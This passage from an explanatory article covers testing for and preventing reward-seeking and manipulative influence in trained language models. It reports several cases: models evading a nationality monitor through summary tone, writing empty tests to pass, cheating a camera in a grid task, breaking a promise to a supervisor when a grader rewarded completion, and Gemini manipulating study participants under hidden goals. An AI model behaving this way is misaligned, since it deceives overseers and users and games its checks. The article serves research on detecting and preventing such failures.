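| A model's unselected text enters its successor's training data | Yes | No, because all the text counts equally |
| Users save the replies they like, and the successor trains on them | Yes | Yes, for the effects that led users to save them |
| A rival company trains on the model's text | No, unless the rival's outputs later return | No credit reaches the original model |

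Small details of the process can change the answers, so someone judging a set-up needs to know how long users stay with one candidate, what the developers measure, and what the next models inherit from the winner. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a "Reward Report", a document they update along with the system to record what it optimises for and how it responds to feedback. This would help an outsider only if it also covered release decisions, since developers can choose which model to keep based on how often users return, even if the training reward doesn't include that rate.

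## Test whether the trained model acts on the incentive

Different rules can earn the same reward, so knowing the incentive in training isn't enough to know what a model learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which looked correct throughout training. Similarly, a model trained on preferences may choose an opening because of where it leads, or it may repeat openings that used to score well. To find out which, a tester has to change where the opening leads and see whether the model's choice changes too.

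A model's behaviour can look far-sighted for three reasons other than the incentive. The model may be imitating people who plan ahead, since they wrote much of its training text. It may be following an instruction in the prompt. Or it may have picked up a habit that happened to accompany high scores.

Habits can spread surprisingly easily. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose one round of training multiplies each response's probability by a factor $w$ that averages 1. The trait's share then changes by

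$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[ws]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)$$

Suppose 10% of responses end with a cheerful sign-off, and these score 0.6 on average while the rest average 0.5. If training weights responses by their scores, the share with sign-offs rises to $0.1\times0.6/0.51=11.8\%$, even if sign-offs don't affect the score and are just more common in better responses. An increase in a behaviour during preference training is therefore weak evidence that the model is pursuing a goal.

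### A neutral label before an offensive sentence

One test gives the model a choice between two harmless labels, one of which commits it to saying something bad later. Two researchers tried this in 2022 on four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Each prompt contained two statements labelled A and B. In the main prompts, one statement was friendly and the other contained profanity or false claims. The researchers instructed the model to choose either with equal probability, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two labels.

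Three of the four models noticeably favoured the label of the inoffensive statement, compared with the original GPT-3 models and with control prompts. The researchers used more than 1,000 prompts but built them from about 32 pairs of statements and 25 templates, so they advised readers to treat the error bars as too narrow.

OpenAI had trained most of these models by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. This makes the test less informative about reinforcement learning, but selecting finished responses by score can, like reinforcement learning, make an early word more likely because of what followed it.

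The larger problem is that the prompt already contained the offensive statement, next to its label. A model could learn to avoid any word that appears near profanity without considering what it would have to write next. The researchers realised this after running the experiment and designed a follow-up with two kinds of prompt. In one, a bare "A" or "B" is a complete answer. In the other, a coin flip decides which statement the model must say, so choosing a label means repeating the whole statement.

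For each kind of prompt, let $g$ be the log of the harmless label's probability divided by the offensive label's. The useful quantity is

$$g_{\text{repeat}}-g_{\text{label only}}$$

If a model picks the harmless label 70% of the time in both cases, the difference in log-odds is zero and association alone explains the bias. If it picks that label 85% of the time when it expects to repeat the statement and 70% in the other case, the difference is about 0.89. The researchers had started this follow-up but had no results when they published the first experiment.

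In the comments, one reader asked what such a bias would show if it appeared. Suppose a prompt describes a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive. An ordinary predictor will avoid labels that lead to offensive text, because that text would not fit the description. A second model trained to imitate the first without seeing the prompt will probably avoid them too, and so will a model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for offensive conversations. The reader thought that either all three models should count as short-sighted or none should.

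One of the researchers replied that the explicit prompt explains the bias in the first case, and that training on whole responses makes a far-sighted explanation more likely in the others. But the reader's objection still applies to behaviour, because any of the three can produce the same bias. Only the reinforcement learning penalty rewards a model for what happens after its own choice, and a tester can't tell from the choice alone whether the model was rewarded this way. Comparing the model before and after that training helps, since both versions can receive the same prompt.

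Another commenter questioned the researchers' definition of a far-sighted model as one that accepts a worse prediction of the next word to get a lower loss over several words. Maximum-likelihood training has no such trade-off, because the best predictor of each next word is also the best predictor of the whole text.

This suggests a check for pretrained models. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long, perfectly predictable run of the letter "a". An accurate predictor would give the symbol a probability of 0.01% after "this". A model that steers towards easily predicted text would give the symbol a much higher probability. The researchers mentioned this idea but expected the counting to be difficult with huge training sets.

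A third objection is that a positive result might matter little. A developer can make any language model look ahead within a sentence by using beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and picks the most probable one overall. Few people would expect this to make a model dangerous. The label test can detect steering within a response, but it provides little evidence about steering over days or months.

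### A prisoner's dilemma for a language model

In a stronger test, the model has to give up something now for a later gain. Krueger and colleagues ran such a test on small learners that played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous action, where cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a 2023 forum post, proposes giving the same game to language models but reports no results.

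The main difficulty is communicating the goal to the model. If the prompt tells the model to maximise only its present reward and it cooperates, it may have misunderstood, and a different wording might change its choice. Krueger prefers to fine-tune the model in the game with reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. This training pushes towards defection, so continued cooperation would need another explanation. Krueger would regard it as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign and would suggest not deploying the model until someone had investigated.

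That conclusion is too strong without further checks, because a model could also keep cooperating out of habit. For a choice between two actions, the policy gradient on the log-odds of cooperating is $-0.5\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating. Its magnitude is about 250 times smaller at $p=0.999$ than at $p=0.5$. A model that almost always cooperates at the start rarely tries defecting, so it may take a very long time to learn that defecting earns more reward.

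Imitation is harder to rule out. One commenter thought it a central obstacle to such tests that a language model might cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted person. They suggested checking whether a surprisingly wide range of prompts leads to the same behaviour. A suggestion in reply was to move the game far from anything in the training data, for example by using an invented language. A simpler control would keep the wording and the present rewards but remove the effect on the next round. Imitation prompted by the wording should appear in both versions, whereas a model acting to increase the later reward should cooperate more when its choice affects that reward. Because the wording is the same, the model would have to learn from experience whether its choice has this effect, so the tester should also check that it can predict the next reward.

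A capable model might also recognise the game, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect in order to pass the test. More complicated environments would make this less likely but the result harder to interpret.

### Teaching the model what its grader wants

To avoid putting the goal in the prompt, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believes. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output, including a reward model.

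They taught these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One set might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and leaders at OpenAI who prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no example of AI behavior to imitate.

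The conflict between the two parties is essential. In earlier trials, models that learned only about one party's preference often inferred that others shared it, so a model might follow the grader in an attempt to please the user. Setting the grader $G$ against another party $D$ removes this ambiguity. If $f$ is a feature of the code and $R$ is how often the model uses it, the measure is

$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(G\text{ wants }f,\;D\text{ wants not-}f)-\operatorname{logit}R(G\text{ wants not-}f,\;D\text{ wants }f)$$

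where $\operatorname{logit}R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions from different stages) of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law as a control that should matter little. They needed 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint, to cover three neutral features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions.

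The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Results changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so the later models were not simply more responsive to any authority in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader wanted the task completed and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

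| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke the promise about as often before learning from the documents as after, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. But once the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost stopped breaking the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

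To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The test usually identified the right party, though the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests, which Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained. On one feature of short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

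This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on what it thinks will be rewarded. It is weaker evidence about preference training, because the invented documents described an automated code grader and the tests did not check whether the model valued effects on a user or on later training. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run on mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not measure.

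A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs strongly enough to reveal it.

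Reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from August 2026 by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which invited cheating. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, but it misbehaved on such tests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A test that includes only ordinary conversations could miss this behaviour.

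### When training favours reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One hypothesis worth testing comes from *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

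A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has its own successful habit, which starts out 1,000 times as probable as reasoning about the grader, and both strategies earn the same reward. Reinforcing a strategy at every training step would multiply its weight by 3,000. Training reinforces each habit only in its own environment, but it reinforces reasoning about the grader in all of them.

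| Number of environments | Growth of each habit | Growth of reasoning about the grader | More probable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 times | 3,000 times | The habit, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 55 times | 3,000 times | The habit, by 18 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 3,000 times | Reasoning about the grader, by 1.3 to 1 |

This assumes that reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between environments and that habits don't transfer at all, so the exact crossover means little. An intention to be helpful could also work in every environment, and it would gain the same advantage wherever it scored as well as reasoning about the grader. Variety in the environments explains why general strategies spread, but training would favor seeking a high score over doing what the developers want, or the reverse, only if the two earned different rewards.

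### Rewards that arrive long afterwards

Suppose a developer announces that it will score today's answers in a year. Whether a reward-seeking model would respond depends on what it counts as reward. A model that seeks a high score on the current task has no reason to respond unless it sees the later score as part of that task, while one that seeks any score the developer will ever assign to its actions might respond strongly. If every score in training arrived within minutes, both aims led to the same behaviour, so training didn't favour either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern in the network that favours actions it believes will lead to high reward, and notes that a model can have motivations without having a coherent long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family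 of motivations that training could favour equally, so evidence of reward-seeking in short tasks doesn't establish how a model would treat distant rewards. Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this by teaching one copy of the model that a grader scores each answer immediately and never revises the score, and another copy that the grader revises the score a year later according to what happened.

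Models sometimes reason about consequences this distant. In about one or two of every thousand test runs, Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 considered, without being prompted, how its actions could become training data and change its future self, according to an Apollo Research statement quoted in *Misaligned!*. Such reasoning is a warning sign, because a model would need it to behave well in training for the sake of a later aim. But written reasoning alone doesn't establish that the expected later effect caused the model's choice, or that preference training taught it to think this way.

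### Measuring manipulation in people

If the suspected effect is on a person's beliefs, the test should measure those beliefs as well as the model's replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's use of manipulative techniques separately from changes in what people believed and did. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

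Participants rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison was with one-sided information rather than with no influence. In two versions of the conversation, the model had a hidden goal. In one it was told to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other it was told not to deceive the participant or invent information. Afterwards participants rated their view again and chose whether to commit to an action and whether to put money behind it.

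The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the effects varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A developer who counted flattering or misleading phrases could therefore miss an influential model, or raise an alarm about one whose manipulation had little effect. Changed beliefs don't prove manipulation either, because good evidence also changes minds. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

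The prompt supplied the goal in both versions of the conversation, so the study measured what the model can do when asked, not whether training gave it an incentive to influence people. Researchers could test for that incentive by giving the same tasks to the model before and after preference training, with no hidden goal in the prompt. Randomly assigning participants to the two models would prevent differences between their users from explaining the result.

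### A short protocol

The following test applies to any early choice with a later effect that training may have rewarded.

1. Save the model just before preference training and again afterwards. If possible, train a third version for the same number of steps on similar responses that nobody selected by score, to separate the effect of the reward from that of further training.
2. Choose two early actions that are equally good in themselves, such as two neutral labels or two equally useful questions.
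3. Write matched scenarios in which the same action leads to a better or a worse later result. Keep the instructions and immediate rewards the same, and swap which action has the better result in half the scenarios.
4. Check that each version understands what its actions lead to. Use prompts or fine-tuning to teach this, but don't tell the model which result to pursue.
5. Run the scenarios with the later result inside the training episode, then with it outside. Include some with a visible grader and some without.
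6. Run the same test on a model deliberately trained to respond to the later result. If the test can't detect the effect there, a negative result elsewhere means little.

Write $P(a\mid\text{better})$ for the probability of an early action when it leads to the better result and $P(a\mid\text{worse})$ when it leads to the worse one. The measure for each version is

$$S=\operatorname{logit}P(a\mid\text{better})-\operatorname{logit}P(a\mid\text{worse})$$

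and the effect of preference training is $S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}$. Suppose the two probabilities are 55% and 45% before training, and 70% and 40% after it. Then $S$ rises from 0.40 to 1.25. The original 0.40 could come from imitation, but the increase needs another explanation. If the third version shows the same increase, further training is enough to produce it and the reward need not be responsible.

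The tester should decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap between two rates near 50% requires roughly 3,100 independent trials for each of the four rates. Hundreds of prompts built from the same few templates don't count as independent trials.

A change in $S$ close to zero would count against the model acting on the incentive, provided that the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out any effect that matters and the deliberately trained model shows a clear change. If $S$ increases only when the later result falls inside the episode, that would suggest that the model learned to steer only as far as its training rewarded.

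## Choose a remedy and count its cost

A model has an incentive over the future only if its output has some later effect that changes its reward. A developer can break this chain by ending the episode sooner, replacing later rewards with a forecast, or leaving one variable, such as the user's beliefs, out of the reward calculation. Useful behaviour is often rewarded through the same chain, so each remedy also removes some reward that the developer wanted to give.

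### Shorten the episode

The simplest remedy is to end the episode before the effect can increase the reward. In the example of Bob, training on one or two steps would remove the incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A short episode also stops the policy from learning any kind of influence that takes more steps than the episode contains.

Carroll and colleagues proved for a simplified case that permanently changing a person is worthwhile for even a small lasting gain in average reward, if the episode is long enough and the person rates each step by the views they hold at the time.

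If influence lowers later ratings, shortening the episode increases the incentive for it. Suppose an honest headline earns a reward of 2 each time, while a misleading one earns 3 but reduces every later reward to 1. In a one-step episode, the misleading headline earns more. Over five steps, misleading at the start earns a total of 7, while staying honest earns 10. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Yet the best policy over five steps is to be honest four times and mislead at the end, for a total of 11. A longer episode would have the same problem at its last step, because there are no later rewards to reduce.

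For a chatbot, the shortest practical episode is usually one response. With episodes this short, the policy gets no credit for what the user says next, but it can still earn reward by pleasing a rater immediately, as it did in the simulated therapy conversations. It can also earn reward for getting the user to return if the response's label records whether the user came back within a month.

Carroll and colleagues say that short-sighted systems are less capable, but they don't measure by how much. The simulated teaching experiment gives some idea, since the judge preferred teachers trained on whole conversations to those trained on single turns. A short-sighted coding agent would face a similar problem, because it would earn nothing for opening the right file unless someone recognised that this would help later.

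Developers often avoid this problem by rewarding only the final result of a long task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that this leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so agents can find unwanted shortcuts.

### Replace later rewards with a forecast

Another option is to keep the long task but reward each step only for how much an overseer expects it to help with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

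Write $r_j$ for the reward at step $j$. The credit for step $i$ is

$$\text{ordinary training: }\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i+r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The policy works through a task. A step ends when the user, a tool or another part of the environment responds.
2. The overseer scores each step without seeing what it eventually led to.
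3. The developer cuts the record into single-step episodes, each with its own score.
4. A policy gradient update makes each step more or less probable according to that score alone.

Early words in a reply still get credit for later ones, because the whole reply is one step.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies, with the following rewards and forecasts:

| Reply | Reward now | Actual later reward | Forecast | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
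|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Flatter the user | 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 4 |

Ordinary training favours flattery because flattery raises the user's later ratings. MONA favours asking the question because the overseer can see why it would help. MONA would instead favour answering at once if the overseer forecast only 2 for the question, or flattery if the overseer mistakenly forecast 4 for it.

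Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a forum post also titled *MONA*, describe this as moving foresight from the optimisation to the reward. Ordinary training can discover a plan nobody anticipated, simply because it works. MONA rewards a plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a step trained with MONA has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It does have a control incentive on the overseer's approval, so the policy can still gain by making a bad step look good. They accept that MONA therefore can't prevent sycophancy in a single reply. MONA also can't guarantee that a model lacks long-term aims it acquired in some other way.

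### Hidden nationality and easy tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In their main experiments, both methods received the same feedback at every step and differed only in how far into the future rewards counted toward the credit for each action.

In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

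Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, although the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher, whose application the data marked for acceptance, it described the finances favourably. For an English teacher with the same income and expenses, it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

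In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that gave the program an empty list and expected an empty list back, and then a program that always returned an empty list. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so it is hard to say how large the difference would be for a normal model.

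The third task was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the original researchers' data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did what the researchers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's figures confirm the published contrast, but they aren't an independent replication because they use the same data.

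In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the agent learned the intended behaviour. MONA therefore did more than keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

### How good the forecasts must be

In the loan task, the MONA model's decisions matched the data about 70% of the time, while those of a model trained the ordinary way nearly always did. The lower accuracy was acceptable because the more accurate strategy used nationality, but MONA would also have missed a legitimate strategy that the overseer didn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder.

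MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider the case where the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would earn by finishing the task from there. They prove that, with perfect training, MONA then does at least as well as the expert, so it is optimal if the expert is.

When the researchers made the forecasts noisier in the grid task, the agent needed credit from more steps ahead to perform well. A developer can provide this by counting real rewards for a few steps and using a forecast for the rest. A longer horizon usually makes the system more capable and gives it more room to cheat, but not always. For example, one path might give rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another −1, 10 and −100. A policy that looks one step ahead takes the first path, which is better overall, with a total of 91. A policy that looks two steps ahead takes the second path, because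 its first two rewards total 9 and the first path's total −9. With three steps, the policy takes the first path again.

The forecast also has to be independent of the outcome. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because this changed the frozen copy's decision. Scoring a chatbot's reply by simulating the rest of the conversation creates the same problem, because the policy can raise its score by influencing the simulated user.

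This conflicts with the use of hindsight labels, which deliberately include outcomes in the reward. Hindsight labels are more useful than forecasts if raters are likely to believe false promises and can later check what happened, but forecasts are safer if the model might produce a good-looking outcome by means nobody would approve of. For future systems more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts combined with better ways to detect misleading single steps.

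Real overseers will have to learn what to approve. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with ones from simple classifiers, and the best agent never cheated but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The agent may have avoided cheating because it rarely accomplished anything, so the result doesn't settle whether learned forecasts are safe or good enough.

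A commenter on the forum post asked whether MONA would teach a computer-using agent to impress its judges without getting anything done. One of the researchers replied that an overseer who approved a wrong click could approve going back at the next step, so the agent might be inefficient but still useful. The researcher took no position on how this agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

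According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), accurate step-level rewards require expertise and careful annotation, and each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Many developers already score individual steps, a practice called process supervision, but later rewards still reach earlier steps unless developers also block them. In the loan task, ordinary training scored the summary and still taught the model to evade the monitor.

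In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time unless a developer couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures. They considered those systems too weak and low-stakes to justify the loss in performance. Advice based on the weakness of current models goes out of date quickly, so a developer should reassess the risk for each new system. MONA's benefit may be hard to see, because the measured reward reflects the drop in performance but not hidden failures.

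### Leave out credit through a protected variable

A developer may want to reward a reply for helping with a later task, but not for changing the user's political beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such beliefs a "delicate" part of the environment. It's hard to say what they ought to be, and a system that deliberately changes them can easily do harm.

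A simple causal diagram for this case has two paths:

- reply → progress on the task → later rating
- reply → user's beliefs → later rating

Ordinary training counts both a reply's direct effect on the rating and its effect through the user's beliefs. In the causal diagram, a path-specific objective removes the arrow from the reply to the beliefs and any arrow from the task to the beliefs. It then calculates the rating using the beliefs the user would have developed after some default reply.

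Let $U(a,z)$ be the total reward when the system gives reply $a$ and the user's beliefs are $z$. Let $z_a$ be the beliefs that follow from $a$, and $z_{\bar a}$ those that follow from the default reply $\bar a$. Ordinary training maximises the average of $U(a,z_a)$. The path-specific objective replaces $z_a$ with $z_{\bar a}$, giving $U(a,z_{\bar a})$.

Suppose a chatbot can explain a household budget plainly, or spend part of its reply warning the user not to trust human advisers. The plain explanation scores 5. The warning makes the reply less helpful, so it scores 4, but users who believe it give later replies 3 extra points. Ordinary training therefore favours the warning by 7 to 5. If users' beliefs are instead held at their default, the 3 extra points disappear and the plain explanation wins by 5 to 4.

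The system can still respond to beliefs that have changed for other reasons. In a toy example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river to open a short path worth 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but a path-specific agent values the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

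The difficulty is working out what someone would have believed without the system. The researchers suggest three ways to estimate it:

- simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy
- apply a rule for how such beliefs usually change
- hold the beliefs at their starting value

The last option is the easiest, but the estimate gets worse as a person's views change for other reasons.

Experiments can't supply the answer if the effects extend beyond one step. A trial could give some users the reply and others the default, then compare the results. But the objective requires the later rating of a user who has made the progress the reply allows while holding the beliefs the default would have left, and no real user is in that position. A simulator can create this combination if its model of the person is right.

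It's also unclear what a chatbot's default should be, since silence, a bland answer and a rival chatbot could each leave the user with different beliefs. Carroll and colleagues point out that if we judge a system by how people's views would have developed without it, we give up on using it to improve those views. If a tutor's protected variable included everything the student believes, the tutor would get no credit for later benefits of the student's learning. So the variable has to be narrow, and choosing it is a moral decision.

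Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing a system to influence a person only if, under every set of preferences the person might come to hold, they would prefer the result to having no system. This would protect Bob, but it would also stop Diana's trainer from nudging her to exercise. In both cases the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

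Removing the incentive doesn't stop side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated news recommenders whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. Swapping environments between learners slowed the change at first but eventually increased it.

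### What the KL penalty can do

The KL penalty can keep rare behaviour rare, although it doesn't remove any path to the reward. In the earlier example, no response could become more than 7.4 times as probable, so one that the starting model gives once in 100,000 times would still appear less than once in 13,000 times.

The penalty gives less protection in long conversations, because it applies only once to an opening that raises many later ratings. Raising an opening's probability from 10% to 90% creates a divergence of about 1.76, which gives a penalty of 0.88 at a weight of 0.5. If the opening raises each later rating by 0.5, the average gain is 0.4 per turn, so the total gain exceeds the penalty after three turns.

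Large errors in the reward model are another problem. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that penalizing the policy's actions is not enough on its own when these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the starting model writes a certain worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time diverges from the starting model by only 0.08, but its average score is 1 point higher. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million error would be about 5 points, and the same change would add only 0.05 points.

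Farquhar and colleagues' MONA paper adds that distance from the starting model isn't directly related to how dangerous a behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise. A developer who can't detect a harmful strategy also can't tell how strong the penalty must be to prevent it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* mentions an alternative that penalises changes in how often the policy brings about each situation. This is closer to what matters in a conversation, where a small change in wording can greatly affect the user, but it requires a way to measure those situations.

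### Match the remedy to the set-up

| Set-up | Later effects it credits | Remedy that fits | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None through the loss, but selecting texts by their results can credit those results | Check how the texts were chosen, and avoid selecting them by effects on people | Fewer examples of what works, and the model can still imitate manipulative writers |
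| One-response RLHF | Later words in the response, and any result the reward model has learned to predict | Better-informed raters, or hindsight labels where someone can check the outcome | Slower labelling, and hindsight adds credit for later results |
| Preference optimisation on fixed data | Later words in the response, and a user's replies if they affected the ranking | Find out how the developers ranked the pairs, and rank them without later replies if influence is a concern | Less credit for useful questions |
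| Multi-turn training | The user's later replies, and any change in the user that affects the score | MONA, or a path-specific objective if a good simulator exists | Performance depends on the forecasts or the simulator, and a single reply can still mislead |
| Retention rewards | Anything that brings the user back, including dependence | Replace return visits with a judgement of whether the user got the help they wanted | The developer loses a cheap signal, and raters can still make mistakes |
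| Repeated retraining | Changes in users or data that favour the same behaviour in the next model | Collect some labels from people who haven't used the model, and leave return visits out of release decisions | New users may not know what regular users need, and lasting benefits may get less credit |
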